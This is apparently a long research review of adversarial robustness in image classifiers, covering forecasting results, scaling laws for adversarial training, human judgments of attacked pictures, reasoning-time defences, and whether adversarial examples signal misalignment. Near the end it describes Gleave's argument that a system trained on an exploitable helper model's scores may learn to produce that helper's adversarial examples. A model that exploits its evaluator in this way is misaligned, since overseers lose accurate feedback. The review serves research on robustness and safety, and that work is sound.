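The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, far out in the tails. The robustness result was in the lower part of the distribution but inside the interval, so the forecasters had considered a year like this one reasonably possible. They might have given it more weight if the contest platform, Hypermind, had not limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own predictions, complained that the limit made his forecasts much narrower than he wanted. He also expected slower progress than the crowd did on all four benchmarks, which was the right direction only for robustness.

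A single resolution date can also be misleading when the best score rises in jumps. The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, which Google published on the day the question resolved. Until then, the best score had been about 7%. If the contest had closed one day earlier, MATH would have fallen short of its 12.7% forecast, and robustness would not have been the only benchmark to do so.

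One robustness benchmark is a small sample for judging safety research, or even adversarial robustness. Gains on MATH and on CIFAR-10 under attack are also hard to compare point for point. MATH scores started near the bottom of the scale, where a new method can add forty points at once, while the record accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was already two-thirds.

The contest is even weaker evidence about whether scale removes adversarial vulnerability. Forecasters predicted total progress over ten months by any means, including larger networks, more images and new training methods. The field as a whole progressed more slowly than they expected, but this doesn't show how a network ten times larger would have scored, because none of the record entries in those months used one.

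The contest does provide evidence against the hope that robustness would come as a by-product of general progress. Performance on MMLU, MATH and video recognition improved by more than the forecasters expected within the same ten months, while the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not change. This evidence covers only one year and one benchmark, but it is consistent with the earlier results for ordinarily trained networks.

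### The later resolution dates

On MATH, the forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 at how high the 2025 forecast was, but Minerva almost reached it three years early. The best result on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, more than three times the forecast. By 2025, a language model had scored 97.3% on a 500-question subset of the benchmark.

The forecasters could revise their predictions after the first year but again underestimated performance on MMLU. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt said at the time was too low. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

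Steinhardt's review of the second year covered only MATH and MMLU, but the robustness record had begun to rise again. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* lists a 2023 entry with 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy, which used images from a better diffusion model. The forecasters' figure for June 2022 therefore matched the record in June 2023. By 2024 the record was 74%, after Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had scaled up the network, the generated data and the computation together. In the two years after the first resolution date, robust accuracy rose by about seven points, somewhat more slowly than between 2017 and 2021.

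## Scaling adversarial training after 2022

Developers of language models plan large training runs with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many smaller runs, that predict a model's performance from its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 fitted such formulas to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to estimate how much robust accuracy could improve with more computation.

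### A power law with a tiny exponent

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets in four sizes, from 36 to 266 million weights. They varied the loss, the activation function, the length of training and the number of attack steps, and they trained with and without a million generated pictures. They then sorted the runs by computation into 19 groups, took the best robust accuracy in each group, and fitted

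robust accuracy = C · (operations)^0.01.

Ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A network with 60% robust accuracy, about the best of the 320 networks, would rise to 61.4%. To reach 90%, it would need more than 10^17 times the computation. The published exponent is rounded, so the true factor could be anything from about 10^12 to 10^35, but even the smallest of these is infeasible.

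However, many of the high-compute runs used their computation on extra attack steps or repeated passes through the same images, and no run had more than a million generated images. Runs with generated images gained noticeably more from extra computation than runs without them. The exponent is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the number of different images grows along with the network.

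Small training details also mattered more than the formula suggests. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a network for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58% robust accuracy, and got 59.92%. That difference is larger than the gain the formula predicts from 100 times more computation.

### Network size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data much more widely. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of several qualities. Their main formula for the loss is

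L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term is the part of the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the part due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E′ is the floor that remains with an infinitely large network and infinitely many pictures. L itself is the TRADES loss on test pictures, which combines errors on unaltered pictures with instability under attack.

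Image quality enters through the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 when they match:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε.

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Lower-quality images raise the floor, because ε is positive, and reduce the benefit of adding more images, because ζ is negative.

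The team's best network had 366 million weights. It saw 500 million pictures during training, including repeats, drawn mostly from 300 million different generated ones. With the FID of the best generator, 1.65, the three terms are:

- network size: 6.69 / 366,000,000^0.24 ≈ 0.059
- data: 9.89 · 2.65^−0.28 / 500,000,000^0.23 ≈ 0.075
- floor: 0.48 · 2.65^0.16 ≈ 0.561

The total is 0.695. A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts loss to accuracy:

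robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L,

which gives 73.7%. The network's actual score under AutoAttack was 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Such a close match is partly luck, because the line predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

The floor makes up four-fifths of the predicted loss. Even an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many pictures of the same quality would reach only about 84% robust accuracy. The plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict also requires perfect generated pictures, with an FID of 0.

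Adversarial training takes an estimated 7,822 · N · D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data, compared with 6 · N · D for a language model. One reason is that the ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Training the best network took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30, even with unlimited perfect pictures. That computation would occupy 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years. According to the fitted constants, the best network trainable with that many operations would have about 3 trillion weights and train on about 45 trillion pictures.

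These extrapolations depend on the type of curve. At 10^25 operations and roughly the best available image quality, the formula above predicts a loss of 0.61, or about 80% robust accuracy. The team also fitted a plain power law with no floor, which predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88%. The largest runs used to fit the curves had about 1/40,000 of that computation, too little to show which curve is right. I would treat the 10^30 figure as a sign that the present method is very inefficient, not as a measurement.

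The formula was more useful for planning feasible training runs. It implied that the 2023 record network, with 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training data. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%.

### Attacked pictures that people misread

Accuracy could level off below 100% because of a limit of the networks, or because the attacks leave some test pictures with no correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes, then the unaltered versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 also classified the attacked pictures.

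On average, the three people correctly classified roughly 64% of the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 about 44%. The human average was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If people classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The team called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four participants gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 727 invalid pictures, some were merely unclear, but in 39% the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had added features of, for instance, a bird or a deer. Such pictures are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense, as Qin and colleagues had found with capsule networks.

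The benchmark still counts every such picture as an error by the network. To score 100%, the network would have to give labels that people looking at the same pictures would reject. If people score about 90%, the record network is about 17 points behind them, rather than the 26 points between its leaderboard score and 100%.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. This raises their network's score to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points. Applying the proposal to a leaderboard would also be laborious, because AutoAttack changes the images differently for each network and people would have to check them again for every new entry.

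An obvious objection is that three people, all from the team that ran the study, are too few. They classified thousands of pictures each, so chance errors in their individual scores are small. But other people might do better or worse, and the figure of 90% has two further weaknesses:

- Many of the 2,629 pictures are hard without an attack. The network gets 632 test pictures wrong even when nobody alters them, and the three people misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions they saw. Such mistakes account for three or four of the 9.5 points that people lose, so the attack itself costs them about six.
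- The calculation assumes that people make no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures. And the attacks targeted the network, so people never faced changes designed to fool them in particular.

A larger study could therefore move the human figure by several points, and the figure may match the fitted plateau so closely only by coincidence. The evidence that invalid pictures exist is stronger. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had already found in 2023, using larger ImageNet pictures and a different type of budget, that changes computed on robust networks mislead people more easily than changes computed on ordinary ones. The size of the study also can't explain the network's shortfall, because the network would still be 11 points behind if people scored only 85%.

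### Adversarial training on a billion pictures

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and generated copies of them can add only limited variety. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained vision transformers for ImageNet on up to 1.3 billion captioned web images.

Training had two stages to keep the compute manageable. The first used shrunken images and a PGD attack of only one or two steps. The second, which was much shorter, used full-sized images and three steps. Because most web images have captions instead of class labels, both the attack and the training used CLIP's contrastive loss with a fixed text encoder.

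The table shows some of their ImageNet results. Computation is relative to the first row, and robust accuracy is measured with 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. Every network also trained on the standard ImageNet set.

| Network | Largest training set | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
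| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | full ImageNet, 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | full ImageNet, 13 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION, 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp, 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On the standard ImageNet set, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. On the full ImageNet, with longer training, the same change added 2.2 points. Training on more varied images raised ViT-L's robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%, even when the network saw the same total number of images.

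Between the first and last rows, computation increased 77-fold and robust accuracy rose by nearly 16 points. Based on the exponent found by Debenedetti and colleagues, the expected gain would have been about two points. The two studies used different images, budgets and networks, but the gains probably differ mainly because Wang and colleagues increased the number of new images along with the computation.

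The largest network in "Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale", with a billion weights, classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 59.6%. Bubeck and Sellke had guessed that a robust ImageNet model would need at least ten times as many weights, but this network still gets about 15% of the images it normally classifies correctly wrong under attack.

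The network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it was also more robust to other kinds of small change than the best earlier network trained that way. Its accuracy was 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the earlier network. Under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes, its accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 33.8%. These gains are some evidence against the general-failure view, which predicts that robustness to one type of attack will carry over little to others, although all three types make small changes to pixel values.

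Transformers were more robust than convolutional networks only when trained on more data. On the standard ImageNet set, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points of robust accuracy, but with 400 million web images added, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points.

### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Transformers then overtook WideResNets on CIFAR-10 as well. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers that cut each picture into patches of only 2 by 2 pixels. Most of the training pictures came from a diffusion model. The table shows the effects of size and training length in epochs separately.

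| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2, larger | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2, larger | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger network alone added 0.9 points, and training the smaller one three times as long added 1.2. Training the larger network for five times the original length added 3.7 points. The paper compares its 74.97% with the top RobustBench result at the time, 71.07%, but it is only 1.3 points above the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, both networks processed about 500 million images during training.

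The transformers depended heavily on generated images. In a shorter test under PGD, ViT-B/2 had 56.9% robust accuracy when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images were generated. Switching a WideResNet to the new optimiser changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the optimiser did not cause the improvement.

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a larger network and more generated images, about half a point above the 2024 record. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, includes no network with more than 64% robust accuracy on either dataset, so the 2025 scores still appear to be the highest published.

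*VanillaBench* also shows that robustness still lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, no robust network had higher clean accuracy than an ordinary network of matching design. In the closest matches, the robust network's clean accuracy was 4.8 to 7.8 points lower.

### More computation when the model answers

All these networks had to be trained on attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI suggested a way to avoid this in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025). OpenAI's o1 models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and can spend more or less computation on it. The team acknowledged that larger models had brought little or no robustness without adversarial training, but predicted that longer reasoning might "unlock the benefits of scale in adversarial contexts as well". The success rate of several kinds of text attack did fall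 towards zero.

The results for images were much weaker. A version of o1 that accepts pictures classified the 200 pictures in Attack-Bard, which other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose from about 54% to about 60% on these pictures and from about 88% to about 93% on the unaltered versions. Longer reasoning thus made the model better at recognising pictures generally, but its accuracy on the altered pictures remained more than 30 points lower. The test was also mild, because nobody had computed the changes against o1 itself.

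McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, proposed that extra computation helps only if the model can already make sense of attacked pictures. They tested this on versions of the vision-language model LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training. Ordinary LLaVA had none. FARE-LLaVA uses a version of the FARE image encoder fine-tuned on attacks of up to 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA's image training used attacks of up to 8/255 throughout. The table gives accuracy on Attack-Bard, with 30 possible answers per picture, when the models answered directly and when they reasoned first.

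| Model | Unaltered, direct | Unaltered, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning improved the adversarially trained FARE-LLaVA by 9.5 points and ordinary LLaVA by 6.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200. McDonald and colleagues concluded that only the adversarially trained models gained significantly, but the contrast is less sharp than that, because the threshold ordinary LLaVA missed was a strict one. The effect of adversarial training is much clearer, since FARE-LLaVA without reasoning did better on attacked pictures than ordinary LLaVA with it.

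Larger models were also vulnerable. Qwen-2.5-VL, with 72 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion, were right more than half the time on unaltered pictures. On attacked pictures, Qwen-2.5-VL's accuracy was 13.0% without reasoning and 18.0% with it, while Llama-3.2-Vision's was 27.0% without and 27.5% with. Both had to choose among 1,000 answers, so their scores aren't comparable with LLaVA's.

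The team also ran white-box attacks, asking each model about the shape, colour or texture of an object and using PGD to force a chosen wrong answer. As a crude form of extra computation, they repeated a correct description of the object in the prompt and told the model to trust the text over the picture. At a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA. This supports the hypothesis better than the Attack-Bard scores do. But a defence that only increases the number of steps an attacker needs is weak, and a model that follows the text instead of the picture has not improved at recognising images.

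McDonald and colleagues ran the closest test of the original prediction on InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Letting the model write thousands of extra words of reasoning produced large gains on attacked images only after they had fine-tuned its image encoder to resist attacks.

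## What researchers concluded about the narrow-defect view

Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break many published defences, was fairly optimistic about image classifiers in 2020. AutoAttack had just made their scores comparable, and the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising roughly linearly. About four years later, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that trend would have reached about 90% by then. The 2024 record was 74%. Carlini called this a plateau, which is a little harsh, since the record had risen about eight points since October 2020. He advised his audience of alignment researchers to avoid any problem that contains adversarial examples as a special case.

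Carlini was disappointed by how slow progress had been, but slow progress doesn't by itself refute the narrow-defect view that adversarial examples are a repairable technical flaw.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Vision transformers and CLIP were still vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which counts against the views that convolution or small datasets caused the problem. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) already described "longstanding weaknesses" and defences that struggled to keep pace with attacks. They also doubted that data alone would produce robustness to rare natural events. Driving systems trained on petabytes of road data still failed in unusual situations, which can include a stop sign on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer.

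Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI developed the argument from persistence at greater length in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). He wrote that image classifiers remained vulnerable after nearly a decade of intense work, and that language models, robot controllers and Go programs had similar weaknesses. He knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. He presented this record as evidence against an assumption he said safety researchers had often made, that robustness would arrive naturally as systems became more capable and general.

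This is a strong argument against the specific causes that people had proposed, but a weaker one against the general idea that a single narrow defect is responsible. Every classifier in the record learned by gradient descent, mostly from ordinary pictures, and nearly all of them are built from the nearly linear parts that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed in 2014. Researchers changed the architecture, the pictures and the labels but kept these shared properties, so a single flaw in something that nobody changed would have remained.

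*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, and infers that the examples exploit something in the data or in the learning process itself. Even if models share such a cause, it could still be narrow. Mahmood and colleagues also found limits to this transfer, since few attacks computed on a convolutional network fooled a large transformer.

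A narrow defect can also be very hard to remove. Gleave gives the example of cryptography. People have used ciphers for thousands of years, but for decades after mathematical methods spread in the twentieth century, no cipher could withstand a serious attempt to break it. Someone judging by that record in 1950 might have concluded that secure encryption was impossible. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still believed secure when Gleave wrote.

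Poor research may also have prolonged the problem, since a field that accepts flawed evaluations will make slow progress even on a tractable one. In his talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence that had just appeared at a leading computer security conference. The defended network classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the attack supplied with the defence raised the network's accuracy to 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini reasoned that reversing the attack's direction should lower accuracy instead. He changed one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

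The narrow-defect view would predict nothing if no amount of failure could count against it. Gleave proposed a more useful measurement, comparing how fast robustness and ordinary capability improve with scale. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen. On CIFAR-10, the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack has narrowed from 43 percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 21 for the best network of 2025, partly because clean accuracy has little room left to rise. Both of those networks were trained against attacks. For ordinarily trained networks at the same perturbation budget, the gap is still nearly as large as their clean accuracy.

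Another hope was that adversarial examples merely reflect weak systems, and that a classifier as good as a person would make only the mistakes a person makes. Gleave doubted this because his team had trained an adversary that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games. He granted that a more general system might still be robust. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger language models were not consistently more robust unless developers explicitly trained them for safety.

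In 2023 Gleave cited a leading defence for image classifiers with 43% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and a year later Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0%. In a later talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave described the question as open. He said that some 10,000 papers had failed to solve adversarial examples, but that other problems had also resisted more than a decade of research before extra computation and data solved them.

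### The case against the small-perturbation test

Some researchers thought they could learn little from the whole record because the test was artificial. Gilmer and colleagues argued this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They counted well over fifty papers that used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to follow such rules and found none that convinced them.

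Some attackers don't need a change too small to notice. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter, because his viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

The simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues list is to submit an unaltered image and hope the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training often makes this attack more effective because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers concluded that a defence which raises the ordinary error rate should count as making a system less secure unless its developers can show otherwise.

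Goodfellow was one of the paper's coauthors, and he recorded his disagreement in it. In his view, an attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Developers should therefore estimate how often they will face an attacker and choose a classifier accordingly. If a share p of the pictures is attacked, the expected accuracy is

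(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy.

In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended network beat an ordinary one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker. The same calculation for Carmon and colleagues' ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with 500,000 extra images, gives a threshold of about 10%. Few image classifiers face attacks that often, so the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered images is a good practical reason not to use it, but that loss has no bearing on why the ordinary network fails.

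The usual answer to Gilmer and colleagues is that researchers chose small perturbations as an easy first case. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant them as a toy problem that would be simple to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, say that resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that the toy problem is still largely unsolved. Their paper was first titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and by 2026 its title was *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that a field which cannot solve a problem with a clear definition of success has little hope of solving attacks on language models, where even the definition of a harmful answer is disputed.

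Small perturbations are easy to define and measure, but they may not be easy to resist, because the attacker knows every weight and can adjust every pixel. Carlini conceded in his talk that the field may have picked too hard a problem. Human volunteers also misread some of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that a perfect score is the wrong target. The failure to solve this toy problem therefore does not show that every more realistic problem is harder.

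Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the trend could also mean researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. For image classifiers, "largely unsolved" is a fair description, but it leaves out a good deal of progress.

Another experiment by Gilmer and colleagues undermines the reassuring reading of their argument, because it suggests that small perturbations may be too lenient a test. They took Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its budget of 0.3, and changed only background pixels beyond a short distance from the digit's strokes. A person could still read the digits easily, but the network got none of them right. They also drew a single line across each digit at a random angle, without using the network's weights, and typically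 needed about six tries to cause an error. These changes lie far outside the budget, so they don't refute Mądry and colleagues' claim. But they show that a network can do well on the artificial test of small perturbations and still fail on digits that people can read.

### What adversarial training leaves out

Adversarial training partly works. In an interview with Cognitive Revolution for *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that models trained this way usually reach 50%, 60% or perhaps 70% accuracy under the type of attack used in training. He called this good because it is much higher than zero.

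Both sides can cite this result as support. On the narrow-defect view, the usual training loss simply lacks a term for keeping a classifier's label the same when a picture changes imperceptibly. Mądry and colleagues added that term, and robust accuracy rose from zero to 44% and later to 75%. The fault looks narrow because one extra term in the objective can mostly repair it.

On the general-failure view, the whole problem is that the training objective leaves out part of what the makers wanted. They wanted the network to recognise a horse, and it learned something that gave the same answers on ordinary pictures. Adding a requirement makes the network meet that requirement, but the makers then have to think of the next one. Gilmer and colleagues made nearly the same point about the best defences, writing that these optimise the chosen measure directly and that their robustness did not seem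 to extend to other kinds of attack.

Attacks that were absent from training are therefore the best way to distinguish the two views. If adversarial training teaches the network something closer to what people see, robustness should carry over to these attacks, but if it only teaches stability within the stated budget, robustness should stop near that budget's edge. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly recommended testing on attacks defenders do not know in advance, including visible ones.

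The results so far are mixed. The background experiment on MNIST was a very clear failure, but it used a small network from 2017. Wang, Li and colleagues' ImageNet network kept some of its robustness when the attacks changed from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, but the two kinds of attack are closely related. A network that handled rotations, drawn lines and altered backgrounds equally well without having trained on them would be much better evidence for a narrow defect.

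Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, moved further from small perturbations. They tested every pair of four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255. For each pair, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and a search program adjusted the input of an image generator until it produced a picture that one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not distort it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

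People largely agreed with each other. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four networks predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance.

The second result is less damning than it looks, because Reznik and colleagues kept only pictures on which the paired networks preferred opposite classes. One network in each pair agreed with whatever a participant answered and the other didn't, so the four networks had to average about 50% agreement. The result still shows that none of the four stood out. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

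That is a real gap, though it was measured on pictures chosen to be difficult for networks of this kind. Golan and colleagues had also found earlier that when a robust network and an ordinary one gave different answers, people's answers tended to match the robust network's. Adversarial training therefore seems to bring a network's categories closer to people's without making them the same.

### Adversarial examples as misalignment

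The boldest recent statement of the general-failure view comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and ask how many independent directions this set extends in. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then compute

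d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. The result is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in every direction.

The dimension d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. CLIP's sets had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, with similar numbers for "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues infer that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change is always enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values of d, but d was still about 250 for the most robust. Some samples looked like the right animal, but only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks, such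 as one network's "deer" class, with d = 80.

The mismatch is large partly because of how the researchers measured it. Random noise varies in every direction, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the sample is still almost entirely noise and d is close to its maximum. A high d therefore largely reflects the fact that small changes fool the network, which makes its correlation with robustness less surprising than it seems. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people recognise cats in drawings and in grainy pictures that no photo collection contains. The samples themselves are harder to dismiss, because CLIP gave pure static a higher similarity to "a photo of a bedroom" than real photographs usually get with their descriptions, which no person would do.

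Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". "Misalignment" here means that people and networks assign different sets of images to the same class. In discussions of AI safety, the word more often describes a system that competently pursues a goal its makers did not want. There is strong evidence that scale has not cured adversarial examples, but drawing conclusions about misaligned goals from it requires several further premises.

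One view is that whatever gives a classifier the wrong boundaries would also give an agent the wrong aims. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Mądry and Goodfellow, came close to this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They thought the large gap between how people and machines perform under attack suggested a "fundamental difference" in how the two make decisions. Two years earlier, Mądry had thought secure networks were within reach. The two positions are compatible, since training might still remove a fundamental difference.

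On the forum LessWrong, one participant took adversarial examples as a sign that machine learning systems don't necessarily learn what people want them to. Another replied that an image classifier only perceives and can't reflect and correct itself, and that its biases become more like a person's as it gets larger. The growing resemblance is some evidence against a shared cause. The lack of reflection explains less, because models that reason before answering still did much worse on attacked pictures unless they also had adversarial training. The first participant also worried that systems might learn the right values too late to help, perhaps by ten years.

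Evidence from image classifiers gives the least support to the premise that the errors are competent ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of a competent error is a digital assistant that knows how to use a credit card but books a flight to the wrong city. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon isn't carrying out a plan. Gleave agreed that most known adversarial examples look like incompetence, in which the system misunderstands something about the world, and saw them as a reason to expect powerful AI later rather than sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues list robustness and alignment as separate problems, and define alignment in terms of human values that are hard to specify.

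Harmful changes to a picture almost never occur by chance, so a classifier can have countless adversarial examples and still work well for years if nothing finds them. Carlini studies attackers anyway because they reveal the worst case. If a determined attacker can't make a system fail, accidents won't either. But a successful attack shows only that a failure exists, so it doesn't mean that accidents will cause one.

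Gleave argued that training itself can search for adversarial examples. Developers often train a main system to score well with a helper model that stands in for human judgement. If the helper has adversarial examples, training may lead the main system to produce them, because they score well. The main system would then have learned to pursue the wrong thing, even though the helper was only exploitable. Gleave rated this risk high when a main system trains on a helper's scores and low to medium when it only imitates human examples. He did not think an exploitable system was dangerous in itself if its own aims were good.

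A commenter on Gleave's post objected that the helper only has to judge the main system's current outputs correctly, not be robust everywhere, and that people can keep correcting it as those outputs change. Gleave partly agreed, but thought the number of corrections needed might grow exponentially if each one fixed only one weakness. He also granted that regular human feedback makes such training fail more gradually. He considered robustness largely intractable and was more hopeful about training methods that don't depend on it.
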